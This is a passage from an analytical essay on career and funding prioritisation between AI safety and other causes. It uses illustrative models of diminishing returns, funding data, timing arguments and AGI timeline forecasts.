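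| The choice is costly to reverse | Railway gauge lasted, but the American South changed its gauge in two days. QWERTY lasted too, but may have done no harm. | Weakly supported |
| People can tell at the time which result is better | Szilard could, for a Nazi bomb, yet his efforts may have changed little. The designers of 1873 could not. | Weakly supported |

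## Comparing the work with the alternatives

Even if AI will dominate the future and early work can improve the result, a particular person might do more good in another field. She decides only whether one more person works on AI, and one more person may add little to a very important problem if many capable people already work on it.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually estimate what one more person adds by multiplying three factors:

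Importance = good done / share of the problem solved

Tractability = share of the problem solved / proportional increase in work

Neglectedness = proportional increase in work / one extra person

The middle terms cancel, which leaves the good done by one extra person. Suppose that solving a problem completely is worth 1,000 points, that 1% more work would solve 0.1% of it, and that 500 people already work on it. One extra person increases the work by 0.2% and solves 0.02% of the problem, which is worth 0.2 points. If 5,000 people already worked on it, an extra person would add only 0.02 points.

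In the leverage formula, V corresponds to importance, while Δp combines tractability and neglectedness.

Neglectedness matters because returns usually diminish. The first people in a field take the most useful tasks and leave the less useful ones to later arrivals. People often assume that returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of the workforce achieves the same amount. On that assumption, going from 100 people to 200 does as much good as going from 4,000 to 8,000.

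### Two candidate technologies

Suppose 8,000 people want to improve the long-run outcome and can work on either of two technologies. Technology A has a 70% chance of dominating and technology B a 10% chance. The stakes and tractability are equal, and work on a technology counts only if that technology dominates. Now, 7,900 people work on A and 100 on B.

With logarithmic returns, one more person adds value in proportion to the technology's probability of dominance divided by the number of people already working on it. That gives 0.7/7,900, or about 0.00009, for A, and 0.1/100, or 0.001, for B. One more person adds about 11 times as much at B, because A is seven times as likely to dominate but already has 79 times as many people.

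The best split makes the two values equal, which happens when the numbers of people are in the same ratio as the probabilities. So 7,000 people should work on A and 1,000 on B. Moving those 900 people does as much good as recruiting about 1,800 new ones to A.

If returns are linear, each person achieves the same amount however many colleagues she has. One more person then adds seven times as much at A as at B, so everyone should work at A. In an intermediate case, where a field has to quadruple its workforce to double what it achieves, returns follow a square root and B should have 160 people.

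| Returns | What one more person adds at B, compared with A | Best number of people at B |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 11 times as much | 1,000 |
| Square root | 1.3 times as much | 160 |
| Linear | One seventh as much | 0 |

The probabilities are the same in all three rows, so people who agree about which technology will dominate can still disagree about where to work. The shape of the returns gets much less attention than the probabilities, but it matters at least as much here.

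The logarithmic assumption breaks down for very small fields, since it makes the first worker infinitely valuable. In practice, the sixth person to enter a field may achieve less than the sixtieth, because there is nobody to train her, check her work or employ her. Having few workers is therefore a reason to look closely at a field, but not enough reason to join it.

### The case against spreading effort

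Advocates of the strong version of the argument accept that spreading effort makes sense when causes are comparable or returns diminish. But they say no other cause has such large upsides and downsides, and that the returns to AI work are high enough to stay well above those of the next best option even after diminishing.

Even if AI were 100 times as important as everything else combined, and equally tractable, the best allocation under logarithmic returns would still put about 80 of the 8,000 people in other fields. Most advocates could accept that. The serious disagreement is about whether the ratio is anywhere near 100. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that AI is about three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe over the next century. At that ratio, a quarter of the people in the two fields should work on pandemics.

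Some advocates reply that Ord greatly overestimates the danger from pandemics. They think about 1,000 survivors could eventually repopulate the world, and that routine genetic sequencing will catch a virus that spreads without symptoms. Critics answer that survivors might never rebuild a flourishing civilisation, and that biologists can't describe the most dangerous scenarios in public without helping someone to carry them out. If so, the fact that outsiders have never heard a convincing story of extinction by disease is only weak evidence against the danger, but outsiders also have to take the specialists' word that the danger is real.

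One calculation in favour of concentrating on AI assumes that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that one in ten collapses of civilisation would be permanent. A 5% chance that a pandemic causes a collapse then counts as a 0.5% existential risk, a twentieth of the AI risk, so about 95% of longtermists should work on AI. The calculation also assumes linear returns for the first few thousand people, which is inconsistent with dividing people in proportion to the risks. That division is correct for logarithmic returns. With linear returns, everyone should work on AI until there are enough people for the returns to start falling.

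Linear returns were a more reasonable assumption in 2022, when organisations devoted to AI safety employed the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff and there was plenty of obvious work that nobody was doing. The field has grown a great deal since, and even if returns are linear for the first few thousand people, they may not be for the next few thousand.

### People and money

By 2025, AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, with roughly 600 doing technical work and 500 working on policy, advocacy and related tasks. This count leaves out many academics and includes some people whose work has little to do with advanced AI. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer than work on climate change. In *Anthropic,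 OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) thought that the people making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. She based this rough estimate on staffing at AI companies, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the others.

If returns are logarithmic and nothing else has changed, growth from 400 people to 1,100 means that one more person now adds a little over a third of what they would have added in 2022. But AI systems have since become more capable, which has given safety researchers more to study and made the problem more urgent.

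Funding has grown even faster. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gives its figures in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers thirteen funders, including Coefficient Giving.

| Funder and field | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
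| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| Thirteen funders in Manifund's list, AI safety | No total | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion expected |

The totals for the thirteen funders are sums of Manifund's entries. They are rough because many entries are best guesses, some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another, and two funders have no figure for 2025. Even so, the money available has probably more than doubled in a year.

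This affects donors and workers differently. An extra dollar now adds to a much larger pool of funding than it would have in 2024, but a capable worker can use money that might otherwise sit idle. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff's time is the main limit on expanding its impact. It is trying to recruit, so it has a reason to say this, but the funding amounts in the table make the claim believable.

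Not every kind of worker is in short supply. Many research fellowships in AI safety accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably complete one in 2026, a very large number for a field of this size. Organisations mostly struggle to find senior researchers who can supervise the newcomers, people who can run operations, and experienced grantmakers. So returns may be close to linear for an experienced research manager but fall steeply for another promising graduate. Averages for the whole field hide this difference, so a person choosing a career should count the people who do her kind of work.

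For longtermists, biosecurity is the closest rival to AI safety. Coefficient Giving gave about five times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its $34 million to AI and 7% to biosecurity that year, a ratio of about twelve to one (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 2025). If these were the only funders, anyone who accepted Ord's ratio of three to one should give their next dollar to biosecurity. But governments also spend heavily on public health and defence against biological attack, and some of that spending reduces the same risks.

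Other fields can be even more neglected. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that factory farming affects around a trillion animals a year and that work on the problem receives a thousandth of the funding that global health does. A field can also become more neglected. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities in global health, thinks that needs grew after governments cut foreign aid in 2025. Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026.

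The budgets aren't entirely separate, either. Manifund reports that when Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, it now gives the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. These investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

### Whether AI makes other work useless

All these comparisons assume that the alternatives will keep their value, but some people think AI will *undercut* them, for one of two opposite reasons. The optimistic forecast is that AI with the right goals will cure malaria, end factory farming and prevent wars, so working on those problems now is a waste. The pessimistic forecast is that AI with the wrong goals will kill everyone, which would also end those problems. A related view, about timing, is that everyone should wait until AI has changed the situation.

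The hopeful forecast understates the importance of what happens before AI arrives. Mosquito nets last about three years, so AI would reduce the value of nets bought this year only if it eliminated malaria within that time. Even a project that AI makes obsolete in five years may do good until then.

The argument also assumes that the problems persist because of a lack of intelligence. Excellent HIV drugs already exist, but they help only where someone pays for and delivers them. No scientific discovery would have prevented the American aid cuts, which affected HIV programmes among many others and which researchers have estimated could cause 14 million deaths by 2030.

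A rough way to judge whether AI will solve a problem is to list the separate things a solution needs. It might need four: an invention, a way to produce it cheaply, permission from governments, and acceptance by the public. If AI has a 90% chance of supplying the invention and a 50% chance of supplying each of the others, and the four are independent, it has an 11% chance of supplying them all. They are probably correlated, since a very cheap product creates pressure to legalise it, so 11% is probably too low. But the calculation shows why an AI that is good at inventing things may still not solve the problem.

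It also matters whether anyone will use AI to resist the solution. No industry profits from malaria, but meat companies can use AI to make factory farms cheaper and to lobby for them. An AI system that faithfully serves most people's present preferences may also do nothing to oppose factory farming.

Factory farming is a good test because optimists have a specific mechanism in mind. AI might design a cheap way to grow meat without animals. One objection is that building the factories would take years. Optimists reply, fairly convincingly, that investors made rich by AI could pay for many factories at once, so construction might take only a couple of years after the design was ready. The harder obstacle is that many people don't want meat grown in a factory, and governments might ban it. A large price difference could change habits quickly, but nobody has good evidence about how quickly.

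Later AI could make today's research redundant more easily than today's campaigning, as Bostrom's advice to postpone the eternal questions suggests. But some research depends on facts that nobody has collected. For example, AI can't work out from existing publications how many farmed chickens have sores on their feet this year. Somebody has to inspect the birds or install sensors, and sending a person may be cheaper for a while.

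The bleak forecast reduces the value of other work less than it seems to. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, other work keeps its full value in the remaining 90% of cases. A full-scale nuclear war would also make most present projects pointless, yet few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing one. Many people think a catastrophe from AI is much more likely than one from nuclear war. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in a thousand, against one in ten for AI. That is a good reason to put more work into AI, but other work would be useless only if catastrophe were almost certain.

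Suppose a campaign for better conditions on farms would do 10 points of good a year for twenty years, or 200 points. Suppose also that in five years there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and a 40% chance that it ends factory farming. In either case the campaign yields only 50 points, so its expected value falls to 125, or 63% of the original. Now suppose that in two fifths of the remaining cases AI makes farming so cheap that three times as many animals come under the same rules. The campaign yields 500 points in those cases, and its expected value rises to 185, or 93% of the original.

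The example shows why it is unreliable to cut the value of all other causes by a standard amount to account for AI, as some people propose, perhaps by between 50% and 90%. AI can both shorten a project's life and enlarge the problem it addresses, and the balance between these effects varies from project to project.

### The bottleneck argument

Both forecasts depend on a more general line of reasoning:

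1. The arrival of advanced AI is a bottleneck through which the value of the future must pass, and other causes have no significant effect on the future that is independent of it.
2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to help the arrival of AI go well.
3. The only effective way to do that is to work directly on AI safety and closely related problems.

The argument's conclusion is that only direct work on AI is effective. Most people who favour work on AI would not accept a claim this strong, since they can think AI matters most without thinking that everything else is useless. But the argument explains why someone might stop comparing causes altogether.

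The opening premise treats AI as a single event that ends in either utopia or extinction. If AI instead brings many changes, spread over decades and different in each country, much of what people do in other fields will survive it. Nuclear weapons transformed war, but the diplomacy, treaties and conventional forces that came before them still mattered afterwards. Someone who expects a rapid intelligence explosion can reasonably reject this comparison, but her case for a bottleneck is then only as strong as her case for the explosion.

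The last premise fails in two ways. Work in other fields may help make AI go well, and showing that other work is hopeless doesn't show that AI work is better. If the future after AI is too unpredictable for a campaign against factory farms, it may also be too unpredictable for a campaign to regulate AI, which has to survive the same upheaval. If capable AI will solve every problem, it may also solve the problem of giving AI the right goals. Work on AI can even do harm, since people worried about its dangers helped to found and fund some of the companies now racing to build it.

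### Whether AI work outweighs the rest

Advocates have a good reply to this. They can grant that AI leaves most other work about as useful as before without weakening their main claim, which was always that AI work *outweighs* the alternatives because so much depends on AI. Someone weighing her present job against AI work needs to know whether she could do much more good elsewhere, and showing that her job will still be useful doesn't settle that.

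They also suspect wishful thinking, because it would be a strange coincidence if the best causes in a world about to build advanced AI were the ones people had chosen before they expected it. A person who asks only whether AI has made her work pointless will usually find a reason to carry on with a few adjustments.

Defenders of other causes answer that undercutting still counts in the comparison, but they don't accept that AI work nearly always outweighs the rest. Some large projects on climate change or factory farming might do enormous good that AI is unlikely to do by itself. The comparison also depends on what other people fund and what a particular person is good at.

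The advocates are right about which question matters, but that doesn't mean they have answered it. Undercutting can decide which of two options is better when they are close. If AI work does ten times as much good as the farm campaign, it wins whether the campaign keeps 63% or 93% of its value. But suppose the campaign looked 1.3 times as good as the best available AI job before AI's effects on the campaign were counted. If it keeps 63% of its value, it is only about 0.8 times as good as the job, but if it keeps 93%, it is still better, at about 1.2 times. Jobs within one cause differ so much that such close comparisons must be fairly common, even if the average AI job is much better than the average job elsewhere.

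### Work that acts through AI

AI can also make other work more valuable. Advocates tend to be sceptical of this, because a project that people chose without considering AI will seldom turn out to be much better once they consider it. Their scepticism is a sensible default, but there are specific exceptions.

A biological attack requires both the ingredients for a weapon and the knowledge to use them, so controls on the ingredients would become more valuable if AI spread that knowledge. If only 1% of would-be attackers have the knowledge, a control that keeps the ingredients from half of them stops 0.5% of all would-be attackers from succeeding. If AI raises the share with the knowledge to 20%, the same control stops 10%, so it is twenty times as useful. A ban on some future technology for running factory farms more intensively would also become more valuable if AI made that technology practical.

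Work in other fields can also affect how AI turns out. Systems that detect new pathogens, and the international agreements that support them, might help governments respond together to an emergency involving AI. Animal advocates can try to influence the people who will decide the values built into AI systems, and add accurate material about animals' capacities to the training data. Preventing a nuclear war protects the people and institutions that would have to manage AI.

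An indirect route can be better than a direct one. Suppose that a nuclear war in the next decade would lower the chance of a good outcome from AI from 60% to 40%. A specialist who reduces the chance of such a war by one in 10,000 raises the chance of a good AI outcome by one in 50,000. If she would raise it by only one in 200,000 as a newcomer to AI policy, her present job raises that chance four times as much as the new one would, and it also makes deaths from war less likely.

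These figures are invented, and someone who likes her job could easily invent others that favour it. Almost any work can be connected to AI by a long enough chain of effects. Healthier and richer countries may cooperate better, for example, and cooperation may make AI safer, but each step weakens the effect. Such a claim deserves weight when the person making it can say who will do something differently about AI as a result, and has compared the effect with that of a job working directly on AI.

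### Hedging and personal fit

A movement can hedge by sending 7,000 people to one technology and 1,000 to another. One person usually can't, because an eighth of a career is rarely long enough to become good at anything. She also doesn't need to, because the important division is that of everyone's work combined. She can put all her effort into whichever field is short of people.

The same reasoning applies to organisations. 80,000 Hours (2025) decided to put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to AGI, which it thinks companies may develop by 2030. Its existing advice on other problems remains available. This focus can make sense for one small organisation even if it would be a mistake for the whole movement. Coefficient Giving, which is large enough to affect the overall balance, has also increased its giving to global health and farm animal welfare this year.

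But advice to join the neglected field has to include how many people can move before the field loses its advantage. In the example, B's advantage disappears after about 900 people have moved. If 5,000 people read that B is 11 times better and all of them move, the field will have far too many. Haggstrom's puzzle about the two simultaneous proofs has the same cause, which is that a choice that is right for one person when everyone else's choices are fixed can be wrong when many people make it at once.

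Before committing, a person can try to find out which technology is more likely to dominate. Suppose exactly one of two equally crowded candidates will dominate, and she gives the first a 60% chance. If she has 40 working years left and commits to it at once, she can expect 24 useful years. If two years of study would raise her chance of choosing correctly to 80%, she can expect 30.4. With only ten years left in which work could matter, the figures are 6 and 6.4, so the study is barely worth the time.

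Most people can't learn that much about the far future in two years, however. Facts about the job are easier to find and may change the choice just as much: how many others do this kind of work, whether the employer has another candidate nearly as good, and whether she enjoys the work and does it well. A small project is often the easiest way to test the work. Manifund lists grants from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, of up to $20,000 for short projects in AI safety or biosecurity, with a decision in five days on average. BlueDot also offers up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work in either field.

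Transferable skills are another hedge. Someone who knows how a government makes decisions can work on AI, pandemics or nuclear weapons. They probably couldn't do the same in another country, and some official posts require citizenship. Finance, law and management transfer easily. Computer security is useful to AI companies, regulators and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Detailed knowledge of how one type of AI model works is worth more while that type remains important, but may be worth little afterwards.

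Suppose a specialist skill is worth 10 points if the expected technology dominates and 2 if a rival does, while a general skill is worth 7 either way. The specialist skill is then better on average only if the expected technology has more than a 62.5% chance of dominating. General skills also help if career advice changes. A reader asked Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, about the complaint that the organisation keeps changing recommendations that alter people's careers. He replied that the best opportunities change with the situation and as people learn more. He thought the organisation had been too slow to recommend AI more strongly after ChatGPT appeared.

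How much personal fit matters depends on how large the other differences are. With logarithmic returns in the example, someone should choose A only if she would be more than 11 times as productive there as at B. With square-root returns, being 1.3 times as productive is enough, and people commonly differ by that much. Fit also includes how replaceable she is. If an AI safety group would otherwise hire someone 90% as good, she adds the remaining 10%, plus whatever the other candidate does instead. If an experienced manager fills a position that would otherwise stay empty, she adds all her own work there and perhaps that of several researchers whom nobody else could have supervised.

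## Deciding when to work if the date is unknown

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma about when to act. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but know too little about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes Collingridge's summary of the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." The designers of the QWERTY keyboard were in that position in 1873.

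In the leverage formula, waiting raises q, because a worker becomes surer which direction is better, but lowers Δp, because she can change less. Suppose she could shift the odds by 10 in 100,000 today but is only 55% sure of the direction. Her leverage is proportional to 10 × 0.1, or 1. If she waits until it is almost too late, she might be 90% sure but able to shift the odds by only 2 in 100,000, which gives 2 × 0.8, or 1.6. If she acts somewhere in between, she might be 75% sure and able to shift the odds by 5 in 100,000, which gives 5 × 0.5, or 2.5. So there can be a good time to act, but finding it requires some idea of how long the whole process will take, and nobody has a precise idea of that for advanced AI.

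Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that writers who cite Collingridge's dilemma often neglect his remedies. He wanted people to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that tolerate mistakes, and make decisions they could correct later. For example, a company can withdraw an AI model that it runs only on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it has published. Reversible choices make it less important to get the timing right. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions whether the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power still hold for modern research.

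### Which work should come early

The right time also depends on the kind of work, as Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His reason for postponing work is that people find it hard to see far into the future. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that AI was not the main danger, that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Since she could not have known this at the start, she could have waited until she knew more.

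Ord gives four reasons for doing some work early. First, a movement heading in the wrong direction gains more by changing course sooner. Second, skills and good organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them early. Third, money and movements can grow. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though growth slows once the most interested people have joined, and growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse. Fourth, some projects have what he calls serial depth, meaning that each stage must finish before the next can begin. He was least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

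He concluded that in 2014 people should mostly recruit, learn, build up flexible resources and work out priorities, and leave most research on specific risks for later. He found it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He made exceptions for some early research, such as finding out whether a risk was credible or winning over academics.

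This advice relied on a forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, so he assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. The year 2040 is now only 14 years away, and many forecasters expect advanced AI sooner. By Ord's reasoning, specific research should now take up a much larger share of the work than it did in 2014.

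### The price of waiting

Postponed work must be more effective to make up for the risk that it comes too late. Suppose advanced AI has a 25% chance of arriving before 2030, and that work achieves nothing once it has arrived. A project postponed until 2030 then has a 75% chance of being in time, so it must be at least 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as effective as it would be now to be worth the wait.

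Work might also count for more in the worlds where AI arrives early, because fewer people will be ready there. The general rule is:

Required effectiveness = 1 + w × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that AI arrives before the postponed work, and w is how much a piece of work counts if AI arrives early, compared with the same work if AI arrives late. With p at 25% and w at 1, the rule gives 1.33 again. If w is 3, it gives 1 + 3 × 0.25/0.75, or 2, so later work must be twice as effective as work done now.

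An improvement of 1.33 times over three years is about 10% a year, and a doubling is about 26% a year. Ord's nearsightedness alone would not justify the wait, because if research steadily becomes ten times as valuable over thirty years, it gains only 8% a year. The improvement may not be steady, since people might learn most of what they need to know shortly before AI arrives. A student's own progress can also be much faster. Someone who becomes 50% more productive with each year of training should probably continue until her progress slows.

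### Why an early arrival may deserve extra weight

The weight of 3 is only an illustration, but Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, explains where such a weight might come from. He compares safety work aimed at AI that arrives "soon", within twenty years, with work aimed at AI that arrives "later", in twenty to seventy years. He assumes logarithmic returns because nobody knows how hard the problem is. If AI comes soon, there will be less time to work on safety, so each unit of work will count for more. Work aimed at an early arrival also has to be done by people now, whereas people in the future can still prepare for a late one.

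His formula for the direct value of work is:

Value of soon-work / value of later-work = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

The subscripts S and L stand for soon and later. The variable p is the probability that AI arrives in each period, n is how relevant present work will turn out to be, and r is the total work each problem will have received by the time AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the median ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. The researchers thought a late arrival was four or five times as likely as an early one, but their estimates made work aimed at an early arrival about three times as valuable.

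This leaves out Ord's point about growth. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in the total done so far is still a 1% increase when AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives a ratio of 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. On growth effects alone, work aimed at a late arrival was therefore about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at an early one. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth is between the two models and tentatively concludes that people should pay more attention to an early arrival.

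The estimates varied so much that combining the lowest answers to each question gives a direct ratio of 0.12, while combining the highest gives about 150. They are also eleven years old, and Cotton-Barratt counted only arrival before 2035 as "soon". Someone who now thinks arrival before and after 2035 equally likely would replace 0.22 with 1, which raises the two results to 15 and 3. But far more people now work on AI safety, many of them preparing for an early arrival, so the estimate that a late arrival will receive ten times as much work is probably too high. Using the lowest answer to that question, 1.4, reduces the direct ratio from 15 to about 2.

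Cotton-Barratt also suspected that embarrassment keeps people from preparing for unlikely early scenarios. If AI has a small chance of coming soon, a person who spends twenty years preparing for it will most likely look foolish, even if her decision was right.

### How fast to spend money

Spending is easier to postpone than labour because unspent money can earn interest. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk and decides how much to spend each year. The funder can spend on research, which helps make AI safe, or on influence over how people develop it. Spending more in any one year brings diminishing returns, and influence becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

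Research and influence together make the funder more prepared. As preparation increases, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, barely rising at first, then rising steeply, then levelling off. The funder looks for the schedule with the best chance of success, averaged over all the dates at which AI might arrive. The table gives the approximate share of its capital that it should have spent each year between 2022 and 2030.

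| Difficulty of making AI go well | Median arrival in 2030 | Median arrival in 2040 | Median arrival in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The S-shaped curve probably explains the bottom row. When the problem is hard and time is short, the funder must spend quickly to get past the flat part of the curve. With more time, it can save until it has enough money to do so.

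Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, so every figure in the table would mean an increase. For a problem of medium difficulty with a median arrival in 2040, the best schedule did only about 15% better than spending 4% every year. A reliable warning helped more, though nobody knows whether one will come. If the funder learned six months ahead that AI was coming and could spend a tenth of its money in that time, its result improved by 36%.

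*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AI is likely to come early. That is a seventh of the highest figure in the table, so the result depends heavily on the choice of model. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that their model deals poorly with research by people outside the funder's control, and they encourage readers to enter their own estimates.

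They also assumed that the funder's capital would at first grow by 20% a year. One of the main funders they named was the FTX Foundation, which depended on a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. A funder who saves risks losing the money, or the people in charge of it, before they are needed.

### When people expect advanced AI

All these calculations need a timeline. In March 2026, Ord's *Broad Timelines* compared several forecasts, including his own. They don't all concern the same event, so the table shows what each person was predicting.

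| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, early 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | Almost certainly by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% chance between 2027 and some time after 2050 |
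| Dwarkesh Patel, 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a human | 2032 | Broad |
| Toby Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of technological progress | 2038 | 80% chance between 3 and 100 years away |
| Ege Erdil, 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Broad |

These forecasts all predate GPT-6, and Patel has since moved to an earlier date. Ord's view had changed little by July, when he said in an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that transformative AI was likely a decade away.

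Differences in definition explain only part of the spread. In a podcast from about early 2025, two researchers then at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, both estimated when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Ege Erdil said about 35 years and Matthew Barnett said 10 to 15. Erdil was impressed by AI's progress in mathematics but thought that most jobs depend more on carrying out plans and adapting them when something goes wrong, and that AI had progressed much more slowly at these. He acknowledged that he had underestimated both AI's mathematical ability and AI companies' revenue, and had shortened his forecast for AI that could do any remote job from 40 years to 30.

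Forecasters have generally moved toward shorter timelines. Within five years, the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5. Ord concludes that an ordinary reader should have a broad timeline, rather than a short or long one, because well-informed people disagree and most of them are individually unsure. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gives a 10% chance that AI of the kind he describes is more than 25 years away.

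The differences between the forecasts still affect what people should do. Kokotajlo's median implies about a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, so someone who accepts it should postpone work until then only if the work will become at least twice as effective, or four times as effective if worlds with early arrival count triple. Ord gives about a 20% chance of arrival within five years. On his forecast, work postponed for five years would need to become only 1.25 times as effective, or 1.75 times with the triple weight.

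People often postpone work to train. Suppose someone can do one unit of work a year starting now, or train for four years and then do two units a year. She considers three dates when advanced AI might arrive: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045, roughly 1, 9 and 19 years away. If she starts now, she does 1, 9 or 19 units before it arrives. If she trains first, she does 0, 10 or 30.

With a short timeline that gives the three dates chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, starting now yields 5.2 units on average and training yields 6. Training is better even though AI will probably arrive before she finishes it, because she could do so little in one year anyway. If work counts triple when AI arrives in 2027, however, starting now yields 6.4 and is slightly better. With a long timeline that reverses the chances to 10%, 30% and 60%, training yields 21 units and starting now yields about 14, with or without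 the extra weight.

A project that may finish too late can still be worthwhile. Ord once thought there was no time to write another book about existential risk, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. He now thinks that was a mistake. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI arrives before then, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. A person's best option is often several times as good as the next best, so the book could still be the better choice. He suspects that people already working on AI risk neglect projects that need five years or more, while governments and most other institutions prepare too little for AI arriving early.

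Whether to focus on early or late scenarios also depends on the type of work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that experienced people who can start work on preventing an AI takeover immediately should probably focus on the earliest date, since few others could help in time. Funders should focus nearer to 2035, because new organisations need years before they can use large sums. People who want to improve a future in which AI has not taken over, for instance by preventing coups, should focus on 2045, because humanity is more likely to have survived to benefit in that scenario.

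Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most useful if advanced AI arrives by 2027. Outreach to students, support for junior politicians and building a strong safety field in China make much more sense if it arrives after 2035. People who expect a late arrival still can't put off all of this work, because a field that needs fifteen years to mature has to start now to be ready by 2041.

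Forethought's numbers are much less reliable than its reasoning. Its two estimators judged that a future without an AI takeover would be roughly 30% to 50% better if AI research were automated in 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. On these figures, and setting aside how likely each date is, someone should focus on 2027 only if she could reduce the risk of takeover at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that case as in the 2035 case. But the estimators say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

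### Whether a better time is coming

A longtermist could accept a broad timeline and still want to save resources for people who live centuries from now. MacAskill has argued that this may be wise, because the present is very unlikely to be the most influential time in history. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) sets out this argument and replies to it. In MacAskill's sense, a time is influential if spending resources directly at that time does a lot of expected good. Investing money or using one's time to recruit more people who want to do good impartially doesn't count as direct spending.

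Part of the argument is about the odds before anyone looks at the evidence. If people settled just 0.1% of the stars in the galaxy, each with a population like Earth's, a trillion trillion people might live in the future. A person who reasoned as if she were a random member of that group would put her chance of being among its million most influential members at one in a million trillion.

Mogensen objects that this assumes humanity will survive. People who call the present decisive usually do so because they think humanity might soon die out. If it might, a person estimating her chance of being the most influential has to average that chance over the possible population sizes, and small populations contribute most to the average. Suppose a group is equally likely to have ten members or a million. A random member's chance of being the most influential is the average of one in ten and one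 in a million, or about 5%, far higher than the one in 500,000 suggested by the group's average size. Mogensen calculates that a 10% chance that the present generation is the last raises MacAskill's figure by at least thirteen orders of magnitude, to about one in 77,000.

That is still a small chance, but it is only a starting point. Someone who buys a lottery ticket starts with worse odds, yet seeing her number drawn is enough to convince her that she has won. Evidence about nuclear weapons and AI could also outweigh low starting odds, but it would have to be strong.

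MacAskill also notes that a well-educated European in 1600 knew little science, held moral views that most of us would now reject, and had few ways to improve the far future. People today are much better placed to do so, and he infers from this trend that their successors will probably be better placed still. Mogensen replies that anyone deciding whether to spend or invest needs to compare those two options at each date. Suppose a dollar spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1900, 2 in 1960 and 4 today, and a dollar invested at each date did the same amount. Direct spending has become steadily more effective, but this gives no reason to invest, because investing was never the better option.

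He also finds the distinction between spending and investing unclear. Recruiting altruists counts as investing, yet permanently changing a society's values seems to count as spending. If investing just meant using resources now for the sake of the distant future, everything longtermists recommend would be investing.

I think Mogensen's reply rebuts a general presumption in favour of waiting, though it does not show that the present is especially influential. For work on AI, the most important comparison is between the present and the next few decades, because a fund meant to influence how AI develops has to be spent before the outcome is settled. MacAskill's own later view, that an intelligence explosion could soon lead to lock-in, makes it harder to rely on a better opportunity arising.

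### Waiting until AI has changed the world

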